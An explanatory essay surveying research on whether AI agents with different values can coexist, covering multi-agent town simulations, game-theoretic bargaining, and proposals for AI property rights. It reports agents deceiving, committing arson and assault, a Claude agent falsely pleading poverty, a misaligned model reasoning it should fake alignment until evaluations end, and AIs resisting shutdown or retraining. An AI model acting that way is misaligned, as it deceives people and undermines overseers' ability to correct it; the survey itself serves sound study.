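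When all the residents rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Stressing power or stimulation kept the population low, and changing conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition produced a brief boom, apparently because residents became more willing to work with newcomers. But stressing tradition made residents cooperate more and share resources more equally, so whether tradition helped the community depends on how success is measured.

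Residents who valued power betrayed and deceived each other more, but communities without that value were also fragile. In some, residents enforced equality so strictly that nobody had much reason to expand production or add new members.

### Tipping points in mixed communities

Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to only some residents, which more directly tests whether agents with different values can live together. They compared communities of 15 in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of residents had an altered value. The population score changed abruptly when about 25% of residents rejected benevolence, or when about 75% pursued power.

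These thresholds are rough because Zhang and colleagues ran each mixture only three times and tested no percentages in between. In their more detailed results, many of the sharpest changes occurred near 50% instead. The experiments seem to show that a minority of indifferent agents can do disproportionate damage, but not that the critical share is one in four.

In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues altered a value in half the residents and measured how large a shock the community could survive. They estimated the size at which the population was stable and the lower size below which it tended to die out. The gap between the two was 19 residents in communities of unaltered agents. It shrank to about 5 when half the residents rejected benevolence and to about 11 when half rejected power, but grew slightly, to about 21, when half rejected tradition.

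The broad patterns also appeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Mistral model, though the numbers changed. Benevolence had the same effect in a community of 100 agents. The researchers also checked that the prompts changed a Qwen model's questionnaire answers, but did not run the community with it.

### Why both results can be true

Agents in these two experiments had very different options and stakes. Tewolde and colleagues offered binding contracts and mediators that acted as promised, and a player who lost a round lost only points. In CIVA, residents could promise each other anything, but they had no way to make a promise binding, and they could kill each other for food.

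This difference undermines several of the mechanisms. A dead resident can't retaliate, as repeated play requires, or be compensated under a contract. Other residents could punish the attacker, but they would have to work out who was to blame and agree to act while trying not to starve. With nothing else to stop an attack, much depended on whether residents wanted to attack.

So the results are consistent. Contracts and mediators can make up for a lack of goodwill when they cover the harmful actions, and goodwill matters much more when no such mechanism covers them. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to harsh, unregulated settings, and they did not test whether an enforceable ban on attacks would have saved the communities that rejected benevolence.

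Real agreements fall in between, because nobody can write a contract that covers every situation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a proof that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and what would be best for the group. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it. If this is right, mechanisms reduce how much agents need to care about each other, but some concern for others remains useful.

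### Cooperators and aggressors in one population

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied competition between aggressive and cooperative agents in the same population. Four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In populations of 12, agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and the copying continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

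The table gives the percentage of 500 simulations in which the aggressive agents took over, for strategies that the models wrote from a direct description of the game. "Error" marks simulations in which a player's move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite one.

| | A third aggressive, no errors | A third aggressive, errors | Two thirds aggressive, no errors | Two thirds aggressive, errors |
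|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |

If attitudes made no difference to earnings, the aggressive agents would take over in about 33% of simulations when they started as a third of the population, and in about 67% when they started as two thirds. Without errors, they took over much less often, even when they started with a large majority. The cooperative agents earned enough from each other to make up for occasional losses to the aggressive agents. The neutral agents nearly always cooperated with the cooperative agents too, so a neutral takeover was also peaceful.

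Errors removed most of this advantage, presumably because cooperative agents mistook accidents for attacks and retaliated. The worst result came when the models wrote strategies for a realistic scenario, such as a trade negotiation, without game-theory terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies then took over in 77% of simulations with errors, more than their starting share of 67%. Rival firms' agents will often misread each other, so results without errors are probably too optimistic.

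Results from a small population may also not hold for a large one. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions a study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models made outcomes worse for society. That study used hundreds of agents and a different selection process, and nobody yet knows which difference explains the disagreement.

### Four developers' models in one town

The closest thing to a test of coexistence between real AI systems is a simulated town where models from different developers live together. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents jobs, memories, a town hall where they could pass laws, and more than 120 tools. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforced them. Four towns each ran on a single model for 15 days, and a fifth used all four models.

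| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | none |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | extreme |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | extreme |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | low |
| **Mixed** | 3 | medium |

Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them, so survival is a poor measure of how peaceful a town was. The GPT-5-mini agents died out without much fighting, while the Gemini agents all survived amid constant arson and assault. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which one begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none left, more than in any other town.

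In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Crimes made up 0.4% of Grok agents' actions, down from 4.6% when they were only among other Grok agents. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents pick up the norms of those around them, and that a model's safety therefore depends partly on its neighbours.

The agents' roles could also explain some of the change. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published material and ran all ten agents on a newer Grok model. In their second study, an agent named Anchor, whose profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes. In Akkil and colleagues' mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini, so the Grok agents may have improved partly because none of them had the most quarrelsome role.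 But Gemini's Anchor committed only three crimes, so the profile isn't the whole explanation. Akkil and colleagues report detailed figures from only one run of each town, which isn't enough to separate the effects of model, role and neighbours.

### Adding enforcement to a violent town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested the effect of enforcing the town's rules. They compared a town without enforcement to one that blocked harmful actions before they took effect and two that punished offenders afterwards. In one of the towns with punishment, a reported crime was about as likely to be proved as in New South Wales. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain. The table shows totals from five runs of each town.

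| | All crimes | Anchor's crimes | Other agents' crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No enforcement** | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| **Punishment, uncertain proof** | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| **Punishment, certain proof** | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| **Harmful actions blocked** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Punishment didn't deter Anchor, though it may have deterred the other agents. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was looking for, and it went on to attack agents that had reported it. Victims reported few crimes in this study because they had to go to the police station to do so, and the totals varied widely from run to run. But Anchor behaved no better in a later study in which agents could report crimes from anywhere. In that study, the typical gap between a punishment and the offender's next crime was one hour of game time.

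The claim that mechanisms work whatever the agents value holds only for some mechanisms. Blocking an action works on any agent that can't get round the block, but a penalty depends on the agent's values because it works only if the agent would rather avoid it. The same is true of contracts with fines, and Tewolde and colleagues' fines worked on models that had instructions to want points.

Blocking can stop a punch but not a misleading message, like the begging in the Claude town, because no fixed rule can reliably tell whether a message is deceptive. Preventing crime also doesn't make a community thrive. In an earlier study, one of the three towns that blocked all crime still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

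Someone also has to run the system that does the blocking. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town. There were no crimes when the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The victims kept filing complaints and never tried to vote the host's agents out. The same cheating failed when every organisation checked each action against a shared record.

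Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol that did so well here, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. The agents also could not attack the protocol itself, whereas a capable agent in the real world might.

### How far the results carry over

A community of AI agents can behave like a human group overall even when its individual members don't behave like people, which is a reason for caution in treating these communities as small models of human society. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. From nine models, they chose the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human data. As with the people, cooperation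 among its agents fell after the first few rounds and then levelled off.

The individual agents were much more alike than the people were. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. So even if agents and people cooperate at similar overall rates, there is little reason to expect a new rule to affect them in the same way.

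A group of agents from one model may be easier to govern than a group that mixes models. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified 540 agents by how they used a resource, and found that 92% to 100% of each model's agents were the same cooperative type. Some of these agents could avoid insolvency only by taking a lot, which they could have done without harming the others. None took the maximum, and 22% to 32% of them became insolvent. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) found that groups running on a single model had less diverse values than human societies. Mixing models narrowed the difference, but conversation pushed the agents back towards consensus. That would make coexistence easier, but it also means the experiment reveals little about how agents with lasting differences would coexist.

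Values that come from a prompt may also be shallower than values that come from training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts produce temporary tendencies, and a resident told to be indifferent may simply be following the instruction. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) points out that most research on agent societies doesn't check whether agents stay faithful to their assigned identities. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments with games. When the experimenter decides what is at stake, the results mostly follow from the payoffs and don't show what the models would care about if left to themselves.

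The experiments were short, too. Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' towns mostly ran for three simulated days. An agent waiting for a big enough prize before cheating could have looked cooperative throughout.

All of these models are older than the best ones now available. GPT-4o, the model used in CIVA, dates from 2024. It had the lowest average score in Tewolde and colleagues' tests of repeated play, mediation and contracts, and sometimes worked out the best move but then picked one at random to "stay unpredictable". A newer model might work out sooner that merging the factories would feed nearly everyone, but also that a failed attack carries no penalty.

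## Whether restraint survives competition and unequal power

The experiments with groups of AI agents were too short for a small advantage to grow into a large one. Real AI companies reinvest their earnings in more capable systems, which can widen a lead. Someone who thinks AI systems must share values can therefore accept that contracts, norms and retaliation prevent conflict for a while, and still argue that competition will eventually make them ineffective.

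### The argument from competition

The argument has four steps:

1. Restraint costs something, so agents that spend less on it grow faster.
2. Hiding a departure from restraint is cheaper than detecting one.
3. Capable agents are better at gaining further capability, so the gaps between agents widen.
4. Restraint therefore erodes, unless the strongest agents share a commitment to defend it.

To see how the first step works, suppose two AI-run companies start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a year. The other gives up some income to leave a nearby town enough electricity, and grows by 8%. After 40 years the first company is about twice as large as the second, and after 100 years it is more than six times as large. After 250 years it has 99% of their combined resources without having attacked anyone.

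This result assumes that the cost of restraint grows with the company. If the town instead needs a fixed 2 a year, the second company still grows by 8% in the first year, but the burden then shrinks relative to its size, and the first company never gets more than 25% ahead. So a duty to meet people's basic needs might survive competition that would destroy a duty to give them a fixed share of everything. However, a 25% lead could still be enough to win a fight.

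The second step is that punishment may not deter violations that are unlikely to be caught. If a company gains 2 by secretly breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than 20 will deter it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the fine has to be more than 200, and a company that owns less than that can't pay it. This step is more plausible for rules about what a system does inside its own computers than for rules against things that are hard to hide, such as causing a blackout.

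The third step is the least certain. A leader can use its AI to build better AI, but rivals can copy its discoveries, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Even if all three steps are right, the conclusion requires less agreement than people often think. The strongest agents need to be willing to act together against any agent that breaks the rules, but they could have different reasons for this and don't need the same utility function.

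### Local stewards or a common defence

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, discussed these problems with plex, who works on AI safety under that name. plex accepts most of the argument from competition. plex thinks a stronger agent sees further ahead and can steer towards situations that make it stronger still. Humans living among far more capable systems would lose influence even without a war, because a company that asked people to approve its decisions would be outcompeted by one that had stopped asking.

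A rule may not help much if agents do only the minimum it requires. Tang brought up the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels in which superhuman Minds run starships and look after the people aboard. plex imagined the Minds competing for power under a rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans. Each Mind would keep its humans in whatever conditions satisfied the rule with the fewest resources. plex thinks the Culture works because its Minds have something like merged values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive.

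Tang would start with the recommendation systems that already choose what people see online. People would learn to control these, use them to coordinate better, and only then build more powerful AI. The new systems would be local stewards, which Tang calls Kamis, and each would care only about its own community. Communities would settle their conflicts one level up, in a form of polycentric governance with no single top level.

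plex liked every step except the stewards. Greater capability is useful for almost any aim, so a fairly capable system with some say in its own development will tend to outgrow its limits. And if one community let its steward do so, that steward could overtake all the others.

Tang replied that people could come to see unlimited systems as irresponsible, as they did with Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out such chemicals. plex objected that Freon had reasonably good substitutes, whereas unlimited AI would earn much more than limited AI, and that nobody has held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance. Tang answered that the substitutes weren't ready when governments made the commitment, and that the deadline gave companies a reason to develop them.

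This is a good reason not to wait until restraint is easy before agreeing to it. But the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and violations can be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had risen, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI's hidden aims can't be detected this way, although a large data centre's electricity use is hard to conceal.

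plex also doubts that there would be one clear act of cheating. Companies might hand over a few more decisions to AI each month, with every step looking harmless. Tang suggested publishing local measures of harm, such as how quickly a system polarises people, so that everyone could see the damage. plex thought this would help for a time, until capable systems learned to produce good figures without the good results behind them.

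By the end, plex and Tang agreed on quite a lot. Both want a stable arrangement at the top that prevents disasters and leaves plenty of freedom below it. Both would also count it as a success if humanity found that the next step in AI was unsafe and managed to stop. plex expects a stable world with very powerful AI to require a theory of alignment that works at any level of ability, while Tang hopes to build the arrangement upwards from communities. Tang also accepts that well-governed communities could lose to an aggressor that nobody can punish.

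### Two kinds of peace

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argues that peace without a shared commitment is fragile. His example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, they had a *modus vivendi*, a peace that depends on the balance of power, and either side would have dropped toleration once it became strong enough.

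Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which each party endorses shared rules for reasons drawn from its own values. A Catholic might support toleration because they believe forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they believe people should run their own lives. They would still tolerate each other even if one group became much larger. Similarly, one AI might leave the town its electricity because it cares about people, and another because it values keeping agreements.

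John Gray defended modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argues that human goods conflict and that reason often can't rank them, even within one person's life. People therefore disagree about justice as well as religion, and consensus on principles of justice is no more likely than consensus on how to live. They need common institutions in which they can reach compromises. People with very different ways of life can each have their own reasons to want peace, so Gray's modus vivendi is more than a truce between armies. He also thinks some regimes are too cruel to be legitimate.

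Gray's view is persuasive for communities of roughly similar strength. It is less reassuring if one party could become a thousand times more capable than the others within a few years, because that party might then lose its own reasons for wanting peace. Rawls's consensus would survive that change, but it is harder to reach.

Rawls thought a modus vivendi could slowly turn into a consensus, as people who grew up under toleration came to value it. An existing AI might resist such a change in order to protect its current goals. But developers keep training new models, so a habit of restraint among today's systems could still become a value in later ones.

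### What the weaker side can get

Unequal power does not by itself cause war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, when war destroys things they could have divided between them. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result and avoids the destruction.

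Suppose two AI systems want resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of that, and the stronger side would win with probability 0.9. The winner takes the remaining 80. War has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72 for the strong side and 0.1 × 80 = 8 for the weak side. Any split that gives the strong side between 72 and 92 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. Nash's bargaining solution would divide the 20 saved by avoiding war equally, for a split of 82 and 18.

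| Chance that the strong side wins | War is worth to the strong side | War is worth to the weak side | Peaceful shares for the strong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 |
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 72 to 92 |
| 99% | 79.2 | 0.8 | 79.2 to 99.2 |

The range of peaceful bargains is equally wide in every row, so the two sides can keep the peace however unequal they become. But the least the weak side might have to accept falls from 40 to less than 1. If the weak side consists of people who need 5 to stay alive, they could starve under a bargain that counts as peaceful.

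A very capable side may also find less destructive ways to fight. If it would win 99% of the time and war destroyed only 1 of the 100 units at stake, the weak side could get at most about 2 units in a peaceful settlement.

Fearon's result assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are fighting over. He thinks the second assumption is usually safe, because rivals can make side payments or take turns. The more serious causes of war are that each side has secrets and a motive to bluff about its strength, and that neither can make a binding promise. Both problems apply to AI systems, which may be able to hide their abilities.

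### When one side is growing

Promises are harder to rely on when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two sides, equally strong today, are competing for 100 a year. A war now would permanently settle who gets it, but 20 out of every 100 would be lost. Next year, one side's chance of winning a war will rise to 90% and stay there.

A war now is worth 40 a year to the declining side, or 120 over three years. If it waits, it may get only 8 a year from next year on. Even if the rising side gave it all 100 this year, peace would be worth only 100 + 8 + 8 = 116.

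The rising side would like to avoid a war by promising the declining side more in later years, but the declining side has no reason to believe the promise. Once the rising side is strong, it can get 72 of the 100 units of resources each year by fighting, so it will never leave the other side more than 28. Over seven years, the declining side would get at most 268 from peace (all 100 this year, then 28 a year for six years), while war is worth 280 to it.

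*War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, finds this mechanism behind several kinds of war and argues that it is dangerous when shifts in power are large and rapid. If the rising side's chance of winning rose to only 60%, the other side could count on at least 32 a year, and war would look better to it only if it planned at least nine years ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the theory to states racing to build superhuman AI and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before a rival succeeds.

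So the gap described in the third step of the argument from competition threatens peace even before it opens, because agents that expect to fall behind have a motive to strike early. Slowing the leader might help keep the peace, even if its values stayed the same.

### Humans as the weaker party

Humans could end up in the bottom row of the table. In 1751, David Hume imagined a similar case with humans on the stronger side, living among rational creatures too weak to resist anything we did to them. He thought common humanity should make us treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would have no property.

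Gauthier, whose constrained maximisers cooperate only with other constrained maximisers, reaches a similar result. If morality consists of rules that rational agents accept for their mutual benefit, it doesn't protect those who can't contribute. Gauthier accepts that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside it. Humans might also fall outside it once AI systems no longer gained anything from cooperating with them.

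The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. *Prefer Law to Values* asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law kept thieves in check, and would care much less about how its people answered surveys about values. Hanson would choose future robots in the same way. While robots are about as capable as humans, he would want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like people who retire abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live well if the locals respect their property.

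Real retirees have some protections that humans among robots might lack, such as a home government and neighbours who feel sorry for them. Hanson relies instead on robots needing the same law to deal with each other. But they might not need it if they could merge, as Dai suggests.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, which could protect even people who have no power. Anyone who wants to rob the weak has to persuade members who hold most of the group's power to switch sides at the same time, and each person they approach could report them. Members also have to worry that they will be robbed next.

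Suppose ten equally strong AIs each own 10 units of resources, and humans together own another 10. If the AIs rob the humans and share the proceeds equally, each gains 1 unit. But once they have robbed one group, they may find it easier to rob another. If this raises an AI's chance of losing its 10 units by more than 10 percentage points, it does better to leave the humans alone, even if it doesn't care about them.

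This protection fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. It may also fail if an obvious line divides humans from AIs. Each AI could then expect the others to join in against the humans, and could feel safe afterwards because no similar line divided the AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations, friendship and trade between them, and the same laws for everyone.

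The essay also includes the caveat that human law may depend partly on empathy and conformity, which AIs might not have. Few societies rob left-handed people, for example, but we can learn little about law from this because most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway.

### Property and contracts for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can, so that AIs have more to gain from peace. Their proposal is for AIs that plan ahead, have goals that humans don't share, and could do great harm but might lose a war.

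Today such an AI would be its developer's property. The developer could shut it down or retrain it at any time, so the AI would have a reason to resist, and each side would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

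Humans and AIs face another prisoner's dilemma here. Threats of punishment would do little to deter AIs, because they expect to lose everything anyway. The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won. A right not to be shut down, on its own, would burden humans and benefit them little, so AIs would doubt that humans would keep respecting it.

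Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

The model doesn't account for agents caring less about later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would generally just require more trades, but that is true only for very patient agents. If each trade counts *δ* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth 3,000, and no number of trades would make up for a missed chance to attack. These numbers are only illustrative, and bigger trades would make peace easier, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has little reason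 to be patient.

Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. An AI that is better than humans at everything might likewise pay them to look after its servers while it did something more valuable.

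This works if the AI is short of something that humans don't need, such as advanced chips. If it is short of energy, every person it keeps alive uses energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

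To stop AIs from becoming that strong, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, or to spend its money on weapons or political influence. It would also have no right to copy itself freely or to keep its workings private. An AI that owns property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. But regulators would have to catch it breaking the rules, and a secret improvement might be worth more to the AI than any fine.

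The model treats all AIs as a single player. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own the computing resources they run on, and argues that they would benefit from protection against each other as well as humans. This gives AIs with different values a reason to support shared laws, though the strongest AI would need them least.

Some critics fear that giving AIs rights would take away humanity's last defence. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that it would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", and replies that human rights law has always balanced one person's rights against another's. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) likewise argues that existing law would allow people to switch off an AI that had rights, with due process.

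That may answer the legal objection, but a strategic one remains. An AI has less reason to rely on its rights the more easily humans can override them. But if overriding them is slow, a dangerous AI may have time to escape.

### How similar the values would have to be

If neither law nor trade is secure, shared values look more attractive, but it is unclear how closely they would have to match. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith examines the idea, which comes largely from Yudkowsky, that even small differences could be disastrous.

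The reasoning relies on a problem called *extremal Goodhart*. Two measures can give similar results in ordinary cases but different results when someone searches a huge range of possibilities for whatever scores highest on one measure. Suppose one agent judges a life by its happiness, and another by its happiness multiplied by its variety. They will agree about most lives, because happy people usually do a variety of things. But if the first agent controlled the universe, it might fill it with a single blissful moment repeated forever, which the second agent would score as zero because it has no variety.

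Carlsmith points out that humans also have different values from each other. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If trusting someone with the future requires exactly matching values, nobody can trust anyone else with it, or even themselves after a book has changed their mind.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and questions many of the assumptions behind it. But it helps to explain why humans get along without identical values. They share some ethics and also have checks and balances, so they seldom find out what a neighbour would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power.

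A balance of power among AIs isn't enough to protect humans, however. An AI that wants staples and another that wants thumbtacks might agree to get rid of humans and then live in peace with each other. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect themselves, though they don't have to rule.

A commenter on the essay objects to the stronger claim that adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for us. The same reasoning would imply that population growth is bad for everyone already alive, since each new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The commenter accepts that AIs could be different if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

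### What shared values would add

Law and trade protect humans only as long as someone powerful benefits from protecting them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that an AI that cared about people would have a reason to protect them even if they had nothing to offer. If you and an AI each value only your own pleasure, sharing that value does little for you. An AI that wanted you to have pleasure would in principle be far better for you than one that only traded with you.

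An AI that cares only a little about humans might still leave them a share, provided that each further gain matters less to it the more it already has. Suppose it has 100 units of resources to divide, and counts every doubling of its own share as an equal gain. It counts a doubling of the humans' share in the same way, but with a tenth of the weight. It will leave the humans one eleventh of the total, or about 9 units, even if they would have no chance in a war. But if the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one as much as the last, it will leave the humans nothing at the same weight.

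Shared values would also help where nobody is watching, since an agent that cares about the town has no wish to cut off its power in secret. But other agents still have to find out whether it cares, and values may be even easier to hide than conduct. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre or notice a blackout, but an AI that is waiting for a chance to do harm may behave exactly like one that means well. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which wrote in its reasoning that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations.

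The check also has to work more than once. plex worries that when one model helps build the next, the new model could lose whatever made the old one friendly. If each generation had a 95% chance of keeping a commitment, and nobody repaired the losses, the commitment would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. To repair a loss, people or other AIs would have to notice it while they were still strong enough to reverse it.

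## Ethics without empathy

An AI that cared about people would protect them even when it gained nothing. In humans, this care often starts with empathy, as when someone else's pain bothers us. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, or whether one system's inner states resemble another's. AI systems may be unable to treat each other or us ethically if that requires empathy, but if it doesn't, they might be able to do so by reasoning.

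### What empathy could do

Cognitive empathy means working out what someone else thinks, wants or feels, and affective empathy means being moved by it. A person can have a lot of the first and very little of the second, as good con artists do.

Suppose a robot hands out medicine in a nursing home. A resident refuses a pill and asks the robot not to tell the nurses. Empathy could help the robot recognize that the resident, unlike the medicine trolley, has interests. It could also motivate the robot to protect those interests, and help it judge what to do when its instructions don't cover the case.

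People who think ethics doesn't require empathy have a substitute for each of these. Designers could tell the robot who counts, program it to follow moral rules, and give it a formal method for applying them.

They can add that empathy often misleads. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995), people heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list ahead of children in greater need whom they hadn't heard from. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

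### Kant's test in logic

The best-developed formal method for machines comes from Immanuel Kant's idea that reasons are universal. If my reasons justify an action for me, they justify it for anyone who has the same reasons, since good reasoning doesn't depend on who does it. Hooker and Kim turn this idea into a test in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They treat every decision as an *action plan* of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". A plan passes only if the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way.

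Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, write the condition in quantified modal logic, which has symbols for "everyone" and for what is possible. An agent *a* with reasons *C* for action *A* must satisfy

◇<sub>*a*</sub> P( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒<sub>*x*</sub> *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ).

The part beginning with ∀*x* means that every agent *x* takes these reasons to justify the action. The rest of the bracket means that the reasons still apply to *a*, who acts on them. P means that all this is physically possible together, and ◇<sub>*a*</sub> means that *a* can rationally believe that it is.

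Their main example is someone who sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one.

1. The thief has two reasons: wanting an item on display, and being able to get away with stealing it.
2. Suppose that everyone with these two reasons steals.
3. Shops would then lock their goods under glass and install alarms.
4. The thief could no longer get away with it, so one of the two reasons would be false.
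5. The thief can't rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the reasons still held, so the plan fails.

None of this depends on the shopkeeper's feelings. Step 3 is a claim about shops, and Kim and colleagues suggest checking such claims by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. Observation shows whether a plan meets the condition, which is itself derived from logic.

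The test is more flexible than a list of banned acts. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), Hooker and Kim apply it to lying. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies. But the test allows the lie of the Amsterdam office workers who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and lying would still achieve that if everyone in their position did it, even if the police stopped believing them.

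The test also gives sensible results for the two purchasing agents competing for chips. An agent that pads its order to move up the queue fails, because nobody moves up if everyone pads. An agent that offers more money passes, because the highest bidder would still get the batch if everyone did the same. Unlike the self-interested reasons for restraint, the reason this test provides applies even if the agents will never meet again and nobody keeps records.

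But some harmful plans still work when others adopt them too. Sellers who fix prices do even better when every seller joins in. And an agent much stronger than its rivals could still seize their chips if everyone with the same reasons, including the same overwhelming strength, did likewise.

Hooker and Kim therefore add two principles. The first requires an agent to choose, from otherwise ethical plans, one that it can rationally believe will produce the most total utility. This might rule out the cartel, but it brings back the problem of comparing one party's utility with another's. The second forbids plans that the agent must believe will interfere with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. If you plan to cross the road when no cars are coming, a robot may pull you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because your plan never included crossing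 in front of one.

Hooker and Kim defend this principle by arguing that if my reasons justify interfering with you, the same reasons could justify you in interfering with me. I would then be deciding not to do what I have decided to do, which is a contradiction. This argument seems too quick, because a very strong agent could accept that others would be entitled to interfere with it if it were weak, without any conflict among its current plans.

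### Which reasons count

The result of the test depends on how an agent describes its reasons. Suppose a self-driving ambulance has an instruction to use its siren for non-emergency patients, but only between two particular addresses and between nine and ten in the morning. Such trips are so rare that other drivers would still make way for ambulances even if every ambulance followed the instruction, so the instruction passes. A designer could write thousands of such instructions, each harmless by itself, that together would have the ambulance use its siren all the time.

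Hooker and Kim reply that an action plan must give the agent's reasons in the most general form that is still true. If an ambulance driver uses the siren to reach a meeting with the boss, and would also use it to collect the children from day care, the driver's real reason is to be on time. That plan fails because cities would crack down if every driver in a hurry used the siren.

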